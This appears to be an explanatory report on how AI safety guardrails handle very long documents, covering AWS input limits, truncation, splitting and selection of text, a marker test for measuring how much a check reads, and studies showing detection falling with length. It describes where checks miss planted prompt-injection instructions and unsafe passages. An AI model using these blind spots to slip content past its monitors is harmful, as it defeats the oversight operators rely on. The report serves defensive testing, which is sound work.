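# Safety checks on very long documents: input limits around 80,000 tokens and how far the results can be trusted

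## What guardrails do, and where the 80,000-token figure comes from

A guardrail is an automatic check on the text that goes into or comes out of an AI system. It runs separately from the large language model that writes the answers. A company with a customer-service chatbot may pass each customer's message through one guardrail before the chatbot receives it, and each reply through another before the customer sees it. Some guardrails are themselves language models, usually small ones, that classify text as safe or unsafe. Others look for blocked words, compare an answer with a source document, or test it against formal rules.

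*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) observes that developers train and evaluate safety guardrails almost exclusively on short text. Companies now also want to check contracts, rulebooks and reports that run to tens of thousands of words, and whoever sets up such a check has to find out how much text it can take. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, published one such limit, 80,000 tokens, in August 2025. The limit is for a single product and applies to only one of the texts that the product handles.

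Language models read text in tokens, each of which is a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 80,000 tokens are about 60,000 words. The number of pages depends heavily on how much text each page holds. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS paper on the product by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports about 500 tokens per page in a real 274-page document. At that rate, 80,000 tokens fill 160 pages. The product's launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), equates 122,880 tokens with up to 100 pages. That is over 1,200 tokens per page, so 80,000 tokens would fill only about 65 pages. For a document close to a limit, a token count is therefore more reliable than a page count.

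A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached document. A guardrail that is a language model has its own context window, which may be smaller than the main model's. A chatbot can therefore accept a long contract that its guardrail cannot process whole.

### Four kinds of check

The most familiar guardrails are harmful-content classifiers. Chen and colleagues describe such a classifier as a function that labels a text either safe or unsafe. The classifier checks either the user's prompt (input) or the user's question joined to the model's response (output). If a tenant uploads a year of letters from a landlord and asks for a summary, and one letter contains a threat of violence, the classifier should label the whole upload unsafe because of that letter. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard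 are models of this type. Some add a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (a strict setting) or safe (a loose one).

A detector of planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, looks for text written for the AI system instead of the human reader. For example, a supplier's tender might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to rank that tender first. The detector should flag this instruction before an assistant compares the bids. A harmful-content classifier could correctly pass it, since it contains no threat or abuse.

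Grounding checks test whether a source document supports an answer. If a staff handbook gives new employees 20 days of leave and the chatbot answers 25, the check should flag the answer. The check doesn't test whether the handbook is correct and up to date. AWS sells a check of this kind, called "contextual grounding", for applications that fetch passages from a company's documents and give them to the model along with the question.

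Formal verification goes further, but it requires setup before anyone asks a question. Software first translates a written rulebook into a policy model, which is a set of variables and logical rules. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then tests each answer against those rules. *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, a page in AWS's user guide, gives an example of a clear rule: full-time employees with at least one year of continuous service qualify for parental leave. Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that she has worked full time for three years and asks whether she qualifies. If the chatbot says yes, the verdict, called a finding, is Valid, because the answer follows from the rule. If it says no, the finding is Invalid. If she had not said whether she works full time, the finding for "yes" would be Satisfiable, meaning that the answer could be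 right or wrong depending on that missing fact.

Vendors often sell these checks as a bundle. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Bedrock Guardrails* lists content moderation, prompt-injection filtering, grounding checks and formal verification as parts of one AWS configuration. A length limit or accuracy figure for one part may not apply to the others, and one part can't replace another, though a buyer could easily assume otherwise. AWS warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that formal verification doesn't protect against prompt injection, because it validates whatever text it receives, manipulated or not. It also ignores anything the policy model has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim may come back as Valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

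The parts also differ in how they handle a bad result. AWS's content filters can block a text, but its formal check only returns findings. The customer's application has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more detail. If a team switches the check on without writing code to act on the findings, the check won't stop wrong answers from reaching users.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

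Two measures describe how well a content filter works: unsafe recall, the share of unsafe inputs it flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of safe inputs it flags as unsafe. If a filter checks 1,000 documents, 40 of them unsafe, and flags 30 of the unsafe ones and 48 of the 960 safe ones, its unsafe recall is 75% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that flags every document has perfect unsafe recall but also raises a false alarm on every safe document.

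A verifier's most serious error is approving a wrong answer. An and colleagues give the example of an airline chatbot that wrongly tells a customer she is entitled to a refund. If the guardrail approves the answer, the airline may face a legal claim. If the guardrail instead holds back a correct answer, the chatbot can reword it or a member of staff can take over. The AWS team therefore designed its verifier to hold back borderline answers.

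Both errors are called "false positives" because "positive" means whatever a check is meant to detect. A content filter detects unsafe text, so its false positive is a false alarm. The AWS verifier identifies answers it can prove from the rules, so An and colleagues count Valid as positive and every other finding as negative. Their false positive is therefore a wrong approval.

| | Content filter | AWS verifier |
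|---|---|---|
| Positive result | Text labelled unsafe | Answer found Valid |
| False positive | Safe text flagged (false alarm) | Wrong answer passed (wrong approval) |
| False negative | Unsafe text missed | Correct answer not passed |

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses "false positive" the same way AWS does. It presents a verifier that checks whether a model's output obeys its instructions, and it defines a false positive as a pass for an output that breaks them. A low false-positive rate therefore means different things for content filters and verifiers. In a content filter, it means few needless interruptions, but it doesn't show how much harmful text gets through. In a verifier, it means that few of the wrong answers get through, but it doesn't show how many correct answers the verifier holds back. A dashboard that includes results from both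 should label the two rates differently.

### From 80,000 tokens to 50,000 characters

AWS announced a preview of its formal check, called Automated Reasoning checks, on 3 December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024). Amazon Bedrock is the company's service for building applications on language models. AWS announced the general release on 6 August 2025 in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The longer launch post originally gave the document limit as 80,000 tokens. AWS News Feed, a site that tracks the company's announcements, still has that wording in its summary, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, which lists support for large documents "up to 80K tokens".

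Nine days later, AWS changed the number. In a note at the top of the post, dated 15 August 2025, AWS says it updated the post "to clarify the token limit for document ingestion". The post now gives the limit as 122,880 tokens "in a single build", the process that turns a document into rules. AWS did not explain in the note where 80,000 had come from. That figure has been out of date since then, but it still appears in summaries of the first version.

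AWS's list of service limits, *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*, still gives the larger maximum of 122,880 tokens for a source document, along with a 5 MB limit. It marks both as fixed, so customers cannot request more. The user guide's page about creating a policy sets a much lower limit of 50,000 characters and 5 MB, counting images and tables towards the total, and the guide's overview page repeats the limit. At the usual estimate of roughly four characters per token, 50,000 characters is about 12,500 tokens, or 9,400 words. That is about a tenth of the quota and less than a sixth of the original 80,000 tokens.

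AWS does not explain on either page how the two figures fit together. If both apply, the 50,000-character limit is the effective one, because an ordinary text document reaches it long before it reaches 122,880 tokens. It is also safer to plan by, since splitting a rulebook unnecessarily wastes only some hours, but the service may reject a document that is over the limit. Under the character limit, a rulebook of 80,000 tokens (about 320,000 characters) would need at least seven parts. The procedure in the user guide is to build a policy from the first part, then merge the others into it one by one.

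Even when a document is split, AWS caps the finished policy at 500 rules, 200 variables and 50 custom types (lists of permitted values, such as the kinds of mortgage a bank offers). These caps are also fixed, and for a dense rulebook they may matter more than the document's length. When An and colleagues ran their translation software on the 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 types. At the same density, an 80,000-token rulebook would yield roughly 860 rules and 1,150 variables, and it would pass the cap on variables at around page 28. This is a straight-line estimate from one document, and a reviewer could lower the count by deleting duplicate and unused variables. But a customer can attach only two such policies to a guardrail, so a long rulebook full of conditions may fit within the advertised token limit and still be far too big for the product, unless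 someone first cuts it down to the rules that matter for the questions users will ask.

AWS claimed "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch post and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in the release notice of the same day. It has kept this claim longer than the 80,000-token figure, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated it in nearly the same words in June 2026. None of these announcements describes the underlying test or ties the percentage to a document length. An and colleagues report a result above 99%, but for soundness, which counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions and does not account for correct answers held back.

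### The limit applies to the rulebook

All of these document limits, from 80,000 tokens to 50,000 characters, apply to the text the service reads when it builds the rules, not to the text it checks afterwards.

The launch post illustrates the sequence with a mortgage lender. The lender uploads its approval policy as a PDF. The service translates the document into rules, with variables such as the down payment and the credit score, and the lender tests the result on sample questions, corrects it and attaches it to a guardrail. This stage, build time, happens once for each version of the policy. An and colleagues stress that it takes place offline, so that the work is spread over all the later checks. Run time begins when an applicant asks the lender's assistant a question and the assistant replies. Language models then translate the question and the reply into the policy's variables, and the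 solver compares them with the stored rules without going back to the PDF.

The text at run time is typically a question and an answer, often no more than a few sentences. It has its own token limits, and the verifier returns TooComplex, one of the possible findings An and colleagues list, when the text or its logical translation exceeds them. The grounding check has separate quotas for the source, the question and the answer, which AWS does not count in tokens.

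Errors in the two stages also differ in how many answers they affect. If the build drops an exception from the lender's policy, every later answer that depends on that exception is checked against the faulty rule until someone repairs it. A mistranslation at run time affects the verdict on only one answer.

AWS has since taken the same approach to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as moving money or booking flights. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company opened a preview of AWS Greenlight, which uses mathematical logic to verify that an agent will stay within limits the customer defines. Here too the customer supplies the rules in advance, and being able to accept a long set of rules would not show that the service can check a long document.

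Whether the build limits apply to a law firm's 80,000-token contract depends on what the firm wants to check. If it wants to verify a chatbot's answers about the contract's terms, the contract is the rulebook, and the build limits apply. If it suspects that someone has hidden instructions to an AI system in the contract, it needs a detector that reads the contract itself, and AWS's figure for rulebooks does not indicate how much such a detector can read. If it wants to know whether the contract complies with the firm's own drafting rules, those rules are the build-time document and the whole contract is the run-time text. The launch post's promise of support for large documents does not cover that case.

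## Finding out how much of a document the check reads

Before the law firm asks how accurate its detector is, it needs to know how much of the 80,000-token contract the detector reads. Suppose the detector reads only the first 12,500 tokens, about 16% of the contract. If a hidden instruction is equally likely to be anywhere in the contract, even a detector that makes no mistakes on the text it reads will find it only about 16% of the time.

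The firm should start with the maker's documentation but also run its own test of the limit, because other software often sits between the application and the check and may shorten or divide the text first.

### Stated limits

Makers give their limits in tokens, characters, bytes or their own units. At roughly four characters per token, the contract has about 320,000 characters. Bytes are a poorer guide than characters. In plain English text each character takes one byte, so a 5 MB text file holds about 1.25 million tokens, but a PDF of the same size might hold only a few scanned pages. If a limit is in tokens, the count should come from the guardrail's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because the same contract may have a different count under another model's tokenizer.

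AWS measures text for its guardrails in "text units". AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* sets maximum lengths of 100,000 characters for the source, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the answer. In its list of quotas, AWS gives the same limits as 100, 1 and 5 text units, so one unit is about 1,000 characters, or 250 tokens. But the list allows 100 units for the source only in Northern Virginia and Oregon. Everywhere else the maximum is 50, which the user guide doesn't mention. A customer in Frankfurt should therefore plan for a source of 50,000 characters, less than a sixth of the contract. (AWS's limit for rulebooks happens to be 50,000 characters too, but it applies to a different product.)

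AWS lists a maximum rate for its content filters but no maximum length per request. It raised that rate to 200 text units per second in February 2025, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025). The current list still gives 200 for Northern Virginia and Oregon, but as few as 25 for some other regions. The contract is about 320 units, which equals about 1.6 seconds' allowance at the highest rate and nearly 13 seconds' at the lowest. Customers can ask AWS to raise these rates, but not the grounding limits.

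The rate limit may act as a size limit in practice. In March 2026 the developer giulio-leone proposed a change to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI providers, in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*. The developer reported that ApplyGuardrail, the AWS interface that checks a text without sending it to a chatbot, refuses any request over 25,000 characters with error 429. AWS's quota list contains no such maximum, but 25,000 characters is 25 text units, exactly one second's allowance in many regions, and 429 is the code for too much traffic. The developer may therefore have hit the rate limit, in which case a customer in Oregon could send far more at once.

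When a company runs a guardrail model itself, the input limit depends on the model's context window and the settings of the surrounding software. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that classify text against a policy the operator writes, but gives no input limit. OpenAI built them from its gpt-oss models, so operators can look for it in the documentation for those models. The policy counts toward the limit, so a 10,000-token policy leaves 10,000 fewer tokens for the document. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, on software for running Meta's Llama Guard 3, gives no limit either. That software puts each text into a template listing 14 hazard categories, which also takes up part of the context window.

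| Check | Stated limit | Approximate tokens | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS grounding, source | 100,000 characters in two US regions, 50,000 elsewhere | 25,000 or 12,500 | Undated, current in December 2026 |
| AWS grounding, question | 1,000 characters | 250 | Same |
| AWS grounding, answer | 5,000 characters | 1,250 | Same |
| AWS content filters | No length limit listed; 25 to 200 text units per second | 6,250 to 50,000 per second | Same |
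| ApplyGuardrail, as giulio-leone reports | 25,000 characters per request | 6,250 | March 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None in OpenAI's report | Depends on the gpt-oss context window | October 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 | None on Mozilla.ai's page | Depends on the model and its settings | Undated |

A company that uses Azure's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor or another product can add a row from the maker's documentation. The date belongs in the table because limits change. For example, AWS changed its rulebook limit nine days after launch.

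### What happens to text over the limit

A system can reject a document that is too long, cut it short, split it, or check only selected parts. Each method leaves different traces in the response or the log.

Rejection is the easiest to notice, because the application gets an error instead of a verdict. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* reference page lists error code 400 for invalid requests and exceeded quotas, and 429 for throttling, which means refusing requests that arrive too fast. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* page, AWS's grounding check rejects questions longer than roughly 1,000 characters, so a user who pastes a few paragraphs into the chat can trigger an error.

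An error helps only if the application acts on it. If the application blocks only texts marked unsafe, the unchecked contract still goes to the chatbot. Retrying may not help. For a newer interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, AWS's *Using the API* advises customers to retry after a 429 error, waiting longer each time. That works when many requests arrive together, but a single document that exceeds the allowance by itself may fail every time.

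Silently cutting a long document is worse than returning an error, because the system checks what is left and gives an ordinary verdict. A "safe" verdict looks the same whether the check read the whole contract or a sixth of it, so nobody holds the document back. There may even be fewer false alarms, since unread text can't cause them. Staff notice false alarms every day, but they may not hear about a missed passage until it does damage. A cut also usually removes the end of a document, where contracts tend to have their schedules and annexes.

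The response sometimes shows that part of a document was cut. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) documents two counts, the characters "guarded" and the total characters. If the response for the contract gives 25,000 guarded out of 320,000, the guardrail skipped most of it. The response also gives the number of units each filter processed, which should be about 320 for a content filter that read the whole contract. Both character counts cover only the text AWS received, so they can match even if a gateway shortened the contract on the way. The application should therefore compare the total with the length of the original file.

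InvokeGuardrailChecks returns the number of text units each check evaluated but not the document's total, so the application must count that itself. Only the sensitive-information check returns a "truncated" field, and AWS doesn't explain whether it refers to the input or to the list of results. A value of "false" is no evidence that the content filter read to the end. Mozilla.ai's software for Llama Guard returns a token count for the prompt, which the operator can compare with the document's length after allowing for the template. But some programs count tokens before they cut the text, so a full count doesn't prove that the check read the whole document.

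If the system splits a document, the log may contain several requests for that document, or one verdict with the usage added up. The change giulio-leone proposed would split the contract into 13 segments of up to 25,000 characters, check them in order and stop at the first one AWS blocks. One blocked segment would block the whole contract, and the log for a blocked contract would normally cover only part of it. The developer closed the proposal without merging it, so LiteLLM users may not have this feature. The tests also used simulated responses, so they didn't show how AWS itself handles the segments.

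A rule for combining verdicts can also pass the whole text when only one chunk passes. AWS's grounding check tests an answer's relevance to the question chunk by chunk, and if it finds one chunk relevant, it counts the whole answer as relevant. An answer that is mostly off topic can therefore pass this part of the check.

Splitting also affects short texts when a chatbot streams its answer, displaying it as the model writes. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway plug-in, describes a setting that collects a chosen number of tokens, such as 50, before sending them to AWS. LiteLLM can instead recheck everything written so far at regular intervals. This costs more because AWS charges for the same text repeatedly, but each check includes the earlier part of the answer as well as the new part.

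Selection can leave out text of any length. Suppose the law firm's chatbot answers questions about the contract, and the developer labels the contract as the grounding source. AWS uses it only as a reference for testing answers. The content filters and the prompt-attack detector skip it, even if it is one page long, unless the developer adds a second label, "guard_content". The firm could easily believe its contracts were being scanned for planted instructions when none were. A gap between the guarded and total character counts should reveal this.

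A gateway or another model can also select what the check reads. Kong's plug-in checks only the input by default, and another setting determines which parts of the conversation it sends to AWS. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its larger internal model, Safety Reasoner, will assess. If a small classifier wrongly skips a document, the larger model never assesses it, however accurate that model is.

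### A short trial with a marker

A trial needs a marker, which is a short, harmless passage that the check flags when it is submitted on its own. A mild insult may be enough for a content filter, while an invented email address works for a personal data filter and a line of investment advice works for a filter that bans that topic. Each filter needs its own marker, since a blocked word tests only the word filter.

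To test a grounding check, the tester adds an invented detail to the source, such as a cancellation fee of £415, and submits an answer that repeats it. If the grounding score is high when the fee is on the first page and low when it is past the limit, the check probably didn't read that far.

For a limit of 50,000 characters, the tester could prepare one harmless document of 48,000 characters and another of 56,000, using the kind of text the firm normally handles. The tester then makes three copies of each and puts the marker at the start of one, in the middle of another and at the end of the third, which gives six test documents. In the longer document, the end marker must lie entirely beyond the 50,000th character. As controls, the tester also runs the marker alone, which the check should flag, and the two documents without it, which should pass. If verdicts vary between identical runs,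 the tester should repeat each run several times.

The tester should send the test documents through the whole application, with the same file format and labels as real documents. If the application uses ApplyGuardrail, the tester should also request its full output, because by default AWS returns only the results that breach the guardrail's settings.

| Just below the limit | Just above the limit | Likely explanation |
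|---|---|---|
| Flags all three markers | Returns an error each time | The system rejects long input |
| Flags all three | Misses only the end | It cuts off the end |
| Flags all three | Misses only the start | It keeps the latest text and drops the oldest |
| Flags all three | Flags all three | It splits the text, or the real limit is higher |
| Misses only the end | Misses only the end | The real limit is lower than the stated one |
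| Misses markers in no clear pattern | Misses markers in no clear pattern | Detection weakens with length, or the system selects passages |

The last two rows are ambiguous, because a check can also miss a short passage that it did read. To find out which happened, the tester can keep the document's length fixed and move the marker in small steps across the suspected boundary. If the text was cut, the results change abruptly at one position, and a more obvious marker doesn't help. The check was reading that part of the text if it does detect a more obvious marker there.

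Numeric scores make it easier to tell weaker detection from a cut in the text. InvokeGuardrailChecks returns them for severity and confidence, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), but the content filters in ApplyGuardrail report confidence in only four levels, from none to high. A gradual drop in the score as the filler grows suggests weaker detection, while a sudden drop to the control document's score suggests that the text was cut.

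If the maker doesn't state a limit, the tester can search for one by halving. The first run puts the marker at the end of a 320,000-character document. If the check misses it, the next document has 160,000 characters. After each run, the tester lengthens the document by half the remaining gap if the check found the marker, or shortens it by the same amount if it didn't. About nine further runs will locate a sharp cutoff to within 1,000 characters. The tester should repeat the trial after any change to the model, gateway or region, since each can change the limit.

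### When the service chooses the context

AWS has begun to offer a safety check that selects which earlier text to use. *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a summary of the announcement on the news site AiSeek, gives the launch date as 29 November 2026. The application sends its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot) and the earlier turns of the conversation. For each new message, the service selects the parts of that history it rates as relevant and uses them as context for checking the message.

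The preview adds two checks to InvokeGuardrailChecks. The first looks for prompt attacks, including attacks spread over several messages or hidden in the results of an agent's tools. AWS intends it to raise fewer false alarms, for instance when a programmer tells a coding agent to ignore generated files, an instruction that can look like an attack out of context. The second examines users' prompts and an agent's calls to its tools for security threats, such as connections to known malicious addresses or commands that could expose passwords. The application can stop a flagged call, ask the user to confirm it, or log it. The preview is available only to AWS-approved customers in Northern Virginia and Oregon.

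AiSeek found no figures in the announcement for how often either check detects problems or raises false alarms. Selecting passages could help with long sessions because the check has less irrelevant text to process, but if the service leaves out the one passage that matters, the check cannot flag it. The response format that AWS documents for InvokeGuardrailChecks has no field for the passages used, although the preview may add one.

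A customer with access can adapt the marker trial by placing the marker in an early tool result and adding a growing number of harmless turns after it. The customer then checks two new messages, one that refers back to the tool result and one that doesn't. Missing the marker on the unrelated message may be the intended behaviour. If the check also misses it on the message that refers to the tool result, the application shouldn't rely on the session check to cover earlier documents, and should check each one separately as it arrives.

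## Why detection gets worse as the input grows

A guardrail can process a whole document and still miss an unsafe passage in it. Chen and colleagues measured this with a planted-passage test, which puts a short labelled passage into long harmless filler and checks whether the guardrail still gives the right verdict. Across 15 guardrails, average unsafe recall fell from 73% in texts of 256 words to 23% in texts of 32,768 words.

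### Fifteen guardrails and a planted passage

The passages came from 17 public test sets of prompts and chatbot responses labelled safe or unsafe. For filler, the team used chunks of English Wikipedia, leaving out any that at least one of several guardrails flagged. They built texts of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the passage at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Of the 30,400 texts, 17,600 contained an unsafe passage and the rest contained a safe one.

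The table lists the guardrails by unsafe recall at the greatest length. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 15 rows cover 13 models because the team scored two Qwen3Guard models under both strict and loose settings.

| Guardrail (size) | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
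|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard (7) | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner (8) | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict (8) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8) | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| NemotronGuard V2 (8) | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
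| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict (8) | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| NemotronGuard V3 (8) | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 45.9% |
| NemotronReasoning (4) | 77.2% | 23.6% | 14.6% | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose (8) | 56.5% | 39.3% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, loose (8) | 51.5% | 34.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
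| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| WildGuard (7) | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost only 15 points, while PolyGuard, the next best at full length, lost 42. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero. Much of the decline happened at relatively short lengths. At 4,096 words (about 5,500 tokens, or 11 ordinary pages), WildGuard already missed six out of seven unsafe passages.

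False alarms rose by only 1.3 points on average, but they fell in 11 of the 15 rows, sometimes almost to zero. They rose in the other four, and Chen and colleagues attribute the increases to broken output. At 32,768 words, WildGuard gave no readable verdict on 40% of texts, and NemotronGuard V3 gave none on 36%. The team counted each unreadable verdict as a miss if the passage was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe. In a working system, an unreadable verdict can let the document through, just as an unhandled error can.

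The two guardrails that held up best also had high false alarm rates on short texts, 19% and 33%, so part of their advantage may come from flagging more often. This can make a large difference. At full length, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 33.5% of unsafe passages on its strict setting and 10.3% on its loose one.

Detection also depended on where the passage was. In prompts, guardrails did best when it was at the start or end, and the gap between those two positions and the three in the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, recall at the end dropped too, from 55% to 31%. In chatbot responses, guardrails detected passages best at the start at every length. If the law firm pastes its contract into a prompt, a guardrail is therefore most likely to miss an instruction in the middle clauses.

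The subject of the filler made less difference. Recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same subject as the passage, possibly because related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risk. Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the test on six guardrails with other kinds of filler. As the length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell from 69% to 27% with chat conversations, from 84% to 49% with computer code and from 72% to 39% with Chinese Wikipedia. They did not test contracts or rulebooks.

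### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes a text longer and shrinks the unsafe passage's share of it. A 100-word threat is 39% of a 256-word text and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. Chen and colleagues call this dilution. To separate dilution from length, they built a second set of texts by repeating each unsafe passage until it filled the whole input, so these texts grow longer but remain entirely unsafe.

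With repeated passages, unsafe recall fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. With filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. (These averages match the table if each of the 13 models counts once, on its strict setting, which is why they are slightly higher than the 73% and 23% above.) Recall therefore fell 18 points when length increased without dilution and 51 points when it increased with dilution. The 33-point difference is about two thirds of the larger drop.

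That split is rough because repetition also puts unsafe text at the start and end of the input, where guardrails detect it best, so the control removes the problem of position along with dilution. Hundreds of copies of one paragraph may also affect a model in ways a normal long document wouldn't.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the texts with filler by how much of the text the unsafe passage made up. In prompts, guardrails caught 74% of passages that made up at least half the text and 32% of those that made up less than 0.5%. A 100-word passage in an 80,000-token contract makes up about 0.17%, well within the lowest group. This comparison can't separate the two causes, since the smallest shares occur in the longest texts.

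### From attention to verdict

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much it influences the next step. The weights add up to one. Suppose each token of an unsafe passage gets 20 times the weight of a filler token. With 100 passage tokens and 200 filler tokens, the passage gets 2,000 parts out of 2,200, or 91% of the attention. With 40,000 filler tokens, it gets 2,000 parts out of 42,000, or under 5%. The passage's share falls because there are more filler tokens, even though each passage token still gets 20 times the weight of a filler token.

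Chen and colleagues measured the actual attention weights in six guardrails at the last token before the verdict. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. This was much less than the 128-fold growth in the text, so the models still picked out the passage to some extent. The most active 5% of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that a model runs in parallel, accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention on the passage. When copies of the passage filled the input, attention on unsafe text did not fall.

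The model then uses this information to score the possible verdicts and gives the one with the highest score. The margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". If those were the only two options, a margin of +2 would mean an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −0.5 would mean 38%. As the filler grew, margins on unsafe texts narrowed in all six guardrails. In several of them, many margins fell below zero, which flipped the verdict from unsafe to safe even though the evidence had weakened only gradually. With repeated passages, most models' margins stayed level or rose slightly.

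Attention, margin and recall were also correlated, at 0.56 to 0.83, after Chen and colleagues controlled for text length. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that one causes the next, but their experiments on the models are better evidence. On texts of 8,192 words or more, they hid the filler so that the guardrail could attend only to the unsafe passage and its own instructions, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guardrails flagged only 24.0% of the texts, so shortening the text was not enough by itself. The 24.0% also suggests that guardrails sometimes flag an unsafe text for reasons unrelated to the passage, which is a reason for caution about the other figures.

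In another experiment, the team multiplied the attention on the passage by eight in the heads that were best at finding it. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The gain is small beside the loss of 51 points, so weak attention in those heads can't fully explain it. If dilution is the main problem, an obvious remedy is to check the document in segments, so that the passage makes up a larger share of the segment that contains it.

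### Limits of the dilution explanation

Chen and colleagues name context-window limits as one possible reason why recall also fell with repeated passages. These limits can explain some of the worst results but not the general decline. The longest texts in the study have about 44,000 tokens, while ShieldGemma derives from Google's Gemma 2, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, and WildGuard derives from a Mistral model with a window of 32,768. Their near-zero scores at full length may therefore be weak evidence of dilution. But both models' scores had already collapsed at around 5,500 tokens, which fits in either window. Llama Guard 3 derives from Llama 3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, and its recall still fell from 66% to 14.5%.

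The main test stops at little more than half of 80,000 tokens, which is a bigger problem for anyone with a document that long. Another of the paper's tests used inputs of up to 58,000 words, or roughly 77,000 tokens. The average recall of six guardrails fell from 93.3% on the shortest of these inputs to 39.4% on the longest. Dilution is unlikely to be the main reason, since the inputs contain harmful text throughout. Some of the misses came from broken output, because one of the six guardrails gave no readable verdict 88% of the time. Near 80,000 tokens, length itself and unreadable verdicts may matter more than the main test suggests.

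The texts are also artificial, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A paragraph of abuse in the middle of an encyclopedia article is unrelated to the text around it. A real threat in a bundle of letters might be harder to detect, because the writer has phrased it politely, or easier, because the other letters are hostile too. The percentages in the table are therefore poor predictions of how often a guardrail will miss something in a particular company's documents, although detection declined with every kind of filler the team tried.

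### Drift in a model's internal representations

Length can also cause errors in a guardrail that doesn't write a verdict. kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan introduced in 2026, runs a text through an ordinary language model and takes the hidden state at the last token, a list of numbers that represents the text. It compares this list with stored lists for 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. The 13 nearest examples vote on the verdict, and closer ones count for more. A second branch does the same with a small sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. kNNGuard uses the more confident branch, or blends the two if they are about equally confident.

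*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested kNNGuard with two models of about 4 billion parameters, on harmful content and on hallucinations (answers that a source passage doesn't support). It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad text gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On harmful content, the hidden-state branch scored 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for texts of more than 1,000. On hallucinations, its score fell from 0.994 to 0.556, so it did little better than guessing on long texts.

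Ronchetti traces the decline to three problems:

- Hidden states drift as a text gets longer, whatever it is about, and all the stored examples were short. In one of the two models, the similarity between the stored acceptable examples and new acceptable texts was 0.84 for short texts, on a scale where 1 is identical in direction and 0 is unrelated. For texts over 1,000 tokens it was 0.26.
- The sentence encoder discards everything after 256 tokens. In the hallucination test the source passage came first and the answer last, so for every text over 1,000 tokens the encoder never received the answer it was supposed to check.
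- A single list of numbers has to represent the whole text, so one bad sentence among thousands of tokens barely changes it. This is dilution again, in a different kind of guardrail.

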